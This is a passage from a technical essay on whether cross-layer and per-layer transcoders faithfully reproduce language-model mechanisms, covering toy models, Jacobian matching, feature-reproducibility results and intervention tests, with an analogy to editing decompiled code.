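The reason is the factor $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$, the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 12 layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, not 12. The $\tanh$ in the penalty further reduces the added penalty for a feature that is already very active.

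In the XOR network, a two-step solution needs three active features for the input in the table, one each for $e$, $h$ and $i$. If each writes a vector of length 1, their penalties add up to 3 before the $\tanh$. A single lookup feature that writes all three values has a penalty of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. The trained CLT used one feature when the answer was true but two or three when it was false, so the reduction doesn't extend to every input, and this comparison doesn't prove that the lookup table had a lower penalty overall.

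A possible remedy is to penalize the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to 12 layers carries 12 times the penalty of writing to one, for vectors of equal length. The researchers had not tried this when they first described the work. A reader who tried it informally on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. If that result holds up, the lower penalty on extra decoder vectors is not the main cause of the shift towards early layers, at least in that model.

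### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs take shortcuts in real language models, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in an otherwise matched set-up, had about the same number in every layer.

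They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from published transcoders of both kinds and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the top prediction. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with the CLT.

Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that works as intended would also produce them, because merging copies of the same feature would move activity towards the early layers even if no real step were skipped. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to interrupt the connection between layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if later layers merely repeat a feature, but break if they transform it into something new, as in the XOR network.

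In one example the researchers examined closely, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the widely used MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders had separate groups of late features for forms of the word "sell" and for verbs in the present tense. Suppressing the present-tense features changed the prediction to "selling". These features were active in 11 of 20 unrelated lists of verbs and in none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no counterpart to them. Its "sell" features connected mostly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had simply memorized the text.

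Someone using the per-layer transcoders would therefore conclude that the model applies general grammar plus some memorization, while someone using the CLT would see almost pure memorization. The steering results favour the first account, because changing those features affects the original model's grammar. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

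*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compared a CLT with a mechanism in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones, for many starting years. Goodfire found CLT features that did something similar, but some looked more like special cases. One affected the prediction only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. Goodfire had selected its features on a single prompt with the year 11, which may have favoured such narrow features. It also measured each feature's direct effect in isolation. The texts that activated these features most covered a wider range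 of numbers.

### Whether new inputs would settle it

A test on unusual inputs can sometimes expose a lookup table. Suppose we give the XOR network $a=2$, with $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$. The original computes $e=2$ and $f=g=h=0$, so $i=1$. In the simplified table, two terms are zero and the other two are negative before ReLU, so $\hat\imath=0$.

One reader of an early account of the XOR work asked for a test of this kind. The reader thought faithfulness is about how a model behaves on inputs outside its training data, and that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions there. One of the researchers replied that this standard is too weak. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, and so agree on every new input, even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in schools.

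The reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. But researchers also use replacement models to predict what will happen when they change something inside the original. The two multiplication methods differ in this respect, because deleting a partial result that only one of them computes would change only that method's answer. A replacement model used for this purpose has to match the original under interventions as well as on new inputs.

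Šekrst and Geld find the same gap in a more recent kind of round trip. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe another model's activations in English, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. These systems recover about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model.

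### A transcoder that memorizes

Per-layer transcoders can also get the mechanism wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder found this solution almost exactly, with separate features for the positive and negative side of each input. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data. This input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, has the value 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature of the form

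$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b),$$

which recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer has no such special case. The transcoder gained sparsity from it, because the proper solution needs three active features for $p$ and the memorized one needs only one. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strongly training favoured sparsity.

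He also gives a reason why such divergence should be limited. A transcoder has to match the original after every layer, with only one nonlinear step in between. If two sorting programs had to hold the same numbers in memory after every step, they would probably have to use the same algorithm.

This argument is weaker for CLTs. The CLT in the XOR example matched the output of both layers, but it computed the second layer's output directly from the first layer's input. In terms of Olah's comparison, the program had the right numbers after every step but had calculated several steps' worth in advance.

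### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs change when the inputs change slightly. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of these rates of change, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Take a memorizing feature with $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, and suppose it is the only feature active on $p$. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at $p$ are

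$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original and the memorizing feature both return (1, 1, 1) for $p$. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) because its three outputs are independent, but the memorizing feature returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because its outputs change together.

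Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. Computing full Jacobians is expensive, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector $v$ and compares the results. Averaged over many random vectors, this is equivalent up to a constant factor $K$:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2 .$$

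In the toy model, the new term removed the memorizing feature, though some remaining features still differed slightly from the ideal ones. A Jacobian comparison would also reveal the XOR lookup table. For the input traced earlier, a small increase in $h$ raises $i$ by the same amount in the original but has no effect in the CLT.

Olah presents these results as preliminary and describes two problems. First, adding features that barely activate but have large weights could artificially improve a transcoder's match, because such features change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the original's Jacobian contains small effects from those things, and a clean explanation should probably leave them out.

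### How closely real transcoders match

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured this match on the 18-layer model from Anthropic's CLT work. They flattened each Jacobian into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. For the two matrices above, the similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3}\times 3) \approx 0.58$, even though the outputs at $p$ are identical.

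They found that the transcoders' Jacobian match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. An alternative design, in which each active unit applies a whole matrix to the input instead of adding one fixed vector, matched substantially better at the same L0. Part of the reason is that a transcoder with 64 active features can respond to changes in at most 64 independent directions. If the original layer responded equally strongly in 1,000 directions, no such transcoder could score above $\sqrt{64/1000} \approx 0.25$. The ceiling will usually be higher because real layers don't respond equally in all directions, but a low score still doesn't always mean that the features are wrong.

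*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, reports a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a published transcoder and the MLP it replaces in Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of this similarity came from features whose input and output directions are both close to those of the same neuron. Those features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

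The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for features that appeared in both, reasoning that a feature reflecting something real in the model should recur. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Features in the transcoder | Also found in the other run | Share of all features (%) | Neuron-like share of the repeated features (%) |
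|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30 | 78 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20 | 74 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13 | 67 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8 | 62 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2 | 48 |

When a transcoder had about 30 times as many features, only about twice as many reappeared. Features that do not resemble neurons also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions in these runs, which suggests that training shaped them less.

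This is evidence against treating each feature of a large transcoder as a part of the original model. It isn't conclusive, because two runs could divide the same computation into different but equally accurate features. In transcoders trained with JumpReLU, a substantial number of features that don't resemble neurons did reappear. The Jacobian also measures only the response to very small changes, and the researchers did not test larger interventions on the model as a whole.

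They also looked briefly at two published CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a hint that the connections across layers do not reflect the original model's computation. But a feature that correctly merges several neurons from different layers might also not resemble any one of them.

Researchers could judge transcoders more directly if they knew the right features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model to have such features. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. They trained a transcoder with the same width and sparsity on one of these layers, so a perfect copy was possible.

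The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, but this did not mean that it had recovered the layer's actual parts. Korznikov and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the closest one in the transcoder and found an average cosine similarity of 0.709. An average this far below 1 means that many of the vectors were only roughly right. The average gives rarely active neurons as much weight as frequently active ones, so the transcoder may have copied the most active neurons better than the score suggests.

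### Disturbing both models

Interventions test a proposed mechanism more directly. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph shows a "Texas" feature before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento". Because the original model produced this answer, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared if the graph were badly wrong. Šekrst and Geld add that the test is only partly independent, since the features still come from the transcoder.

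Ameisen and colleagues tested many such predictions. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn from the original model and measured how much the later features changed. They then compared these changes with the influence the attribution graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. The graph rarely assigned a large influence to a pair with no real effect, and it rarely missed a large effect.

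Some of that agreement was close to automatic. If one feature writes a vector that another reads directly, removing the first changes the second by a predictable amount, as long as the attention weights stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is the knock-on effects, such as when feature A activates B, B activates C, and C changes the prediction. The 0.72 doesn't separate these effects from the direct ones.

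They also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change to the residual stream of the replacement model and the original model, let both run on, and subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones. This gave a vector for each model at every later layer, showing the effect of the change. With fixed attention weights and error terms, the two models match exactly when undisturbed, so any disagreement came from the disturbance.

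One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Both scores got worse with every further layer. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become far too large or too small, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps the normalization factors fixed. Larger CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

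Many individual interventions worked as expected despite these scores, including the one on "Texas", but those experiments were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed several related features together, checked only whether the effect went in the right direction, and often tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Such results support a rough account of the mechanism but are much weaker evidence for any single connection in the graph, especially one between distant layers.

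### Editing decompiled source and rebuilding it

Programmers run a similar test when they change decompiled source, rebuild it and check whether the change has the expected effect. A source that rebuilds perfectly can still fail, because many sources produce the same bytes. Suppose a Game Boy program loads the address of a text message, which starts at `4A10` in hexadecimal. The source could contain either of these lines:

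```
ld hl, $4A10
ld hl, Message
```

Both assemble to the bytes `21 10 4A`, so comparing the binaries can't tell them apart. If a programmer inserts a two-byte instruction earlier in the program, the message moves to `4A12`. The assembler updates the line that uses the name `Message`, but the line with the fixed number still points to `4A10`, so the program starts reading two bytes before the message.

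The *Link's Awakening disassembly progress report* describes a months-long search through 150,000 lines of that game's code for fixed addresses like this one. Once the developers had replaced them, the source was "shiftable", meaning that people could add or change code without breaking the game. Rebuilding the unedited source cannot test for this property.

Patching can expose errors in recovered types in the same way. If a decompiler splits a 16-byte buffer into two 8-byte arrays that happen to lie next to each other, the rebuilt program may still work. But a security patch that rejects any input longer than `sizeof buffer` would refuse a valid 12-byte input.

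In both examples, the programmer will use the edited program itself, so the edit only has to work there. A researcher who suppresses a feature in a replacement model wants to know what the original network would do. To find out, the researcher has to run a second experiment that makes the same change in the original.
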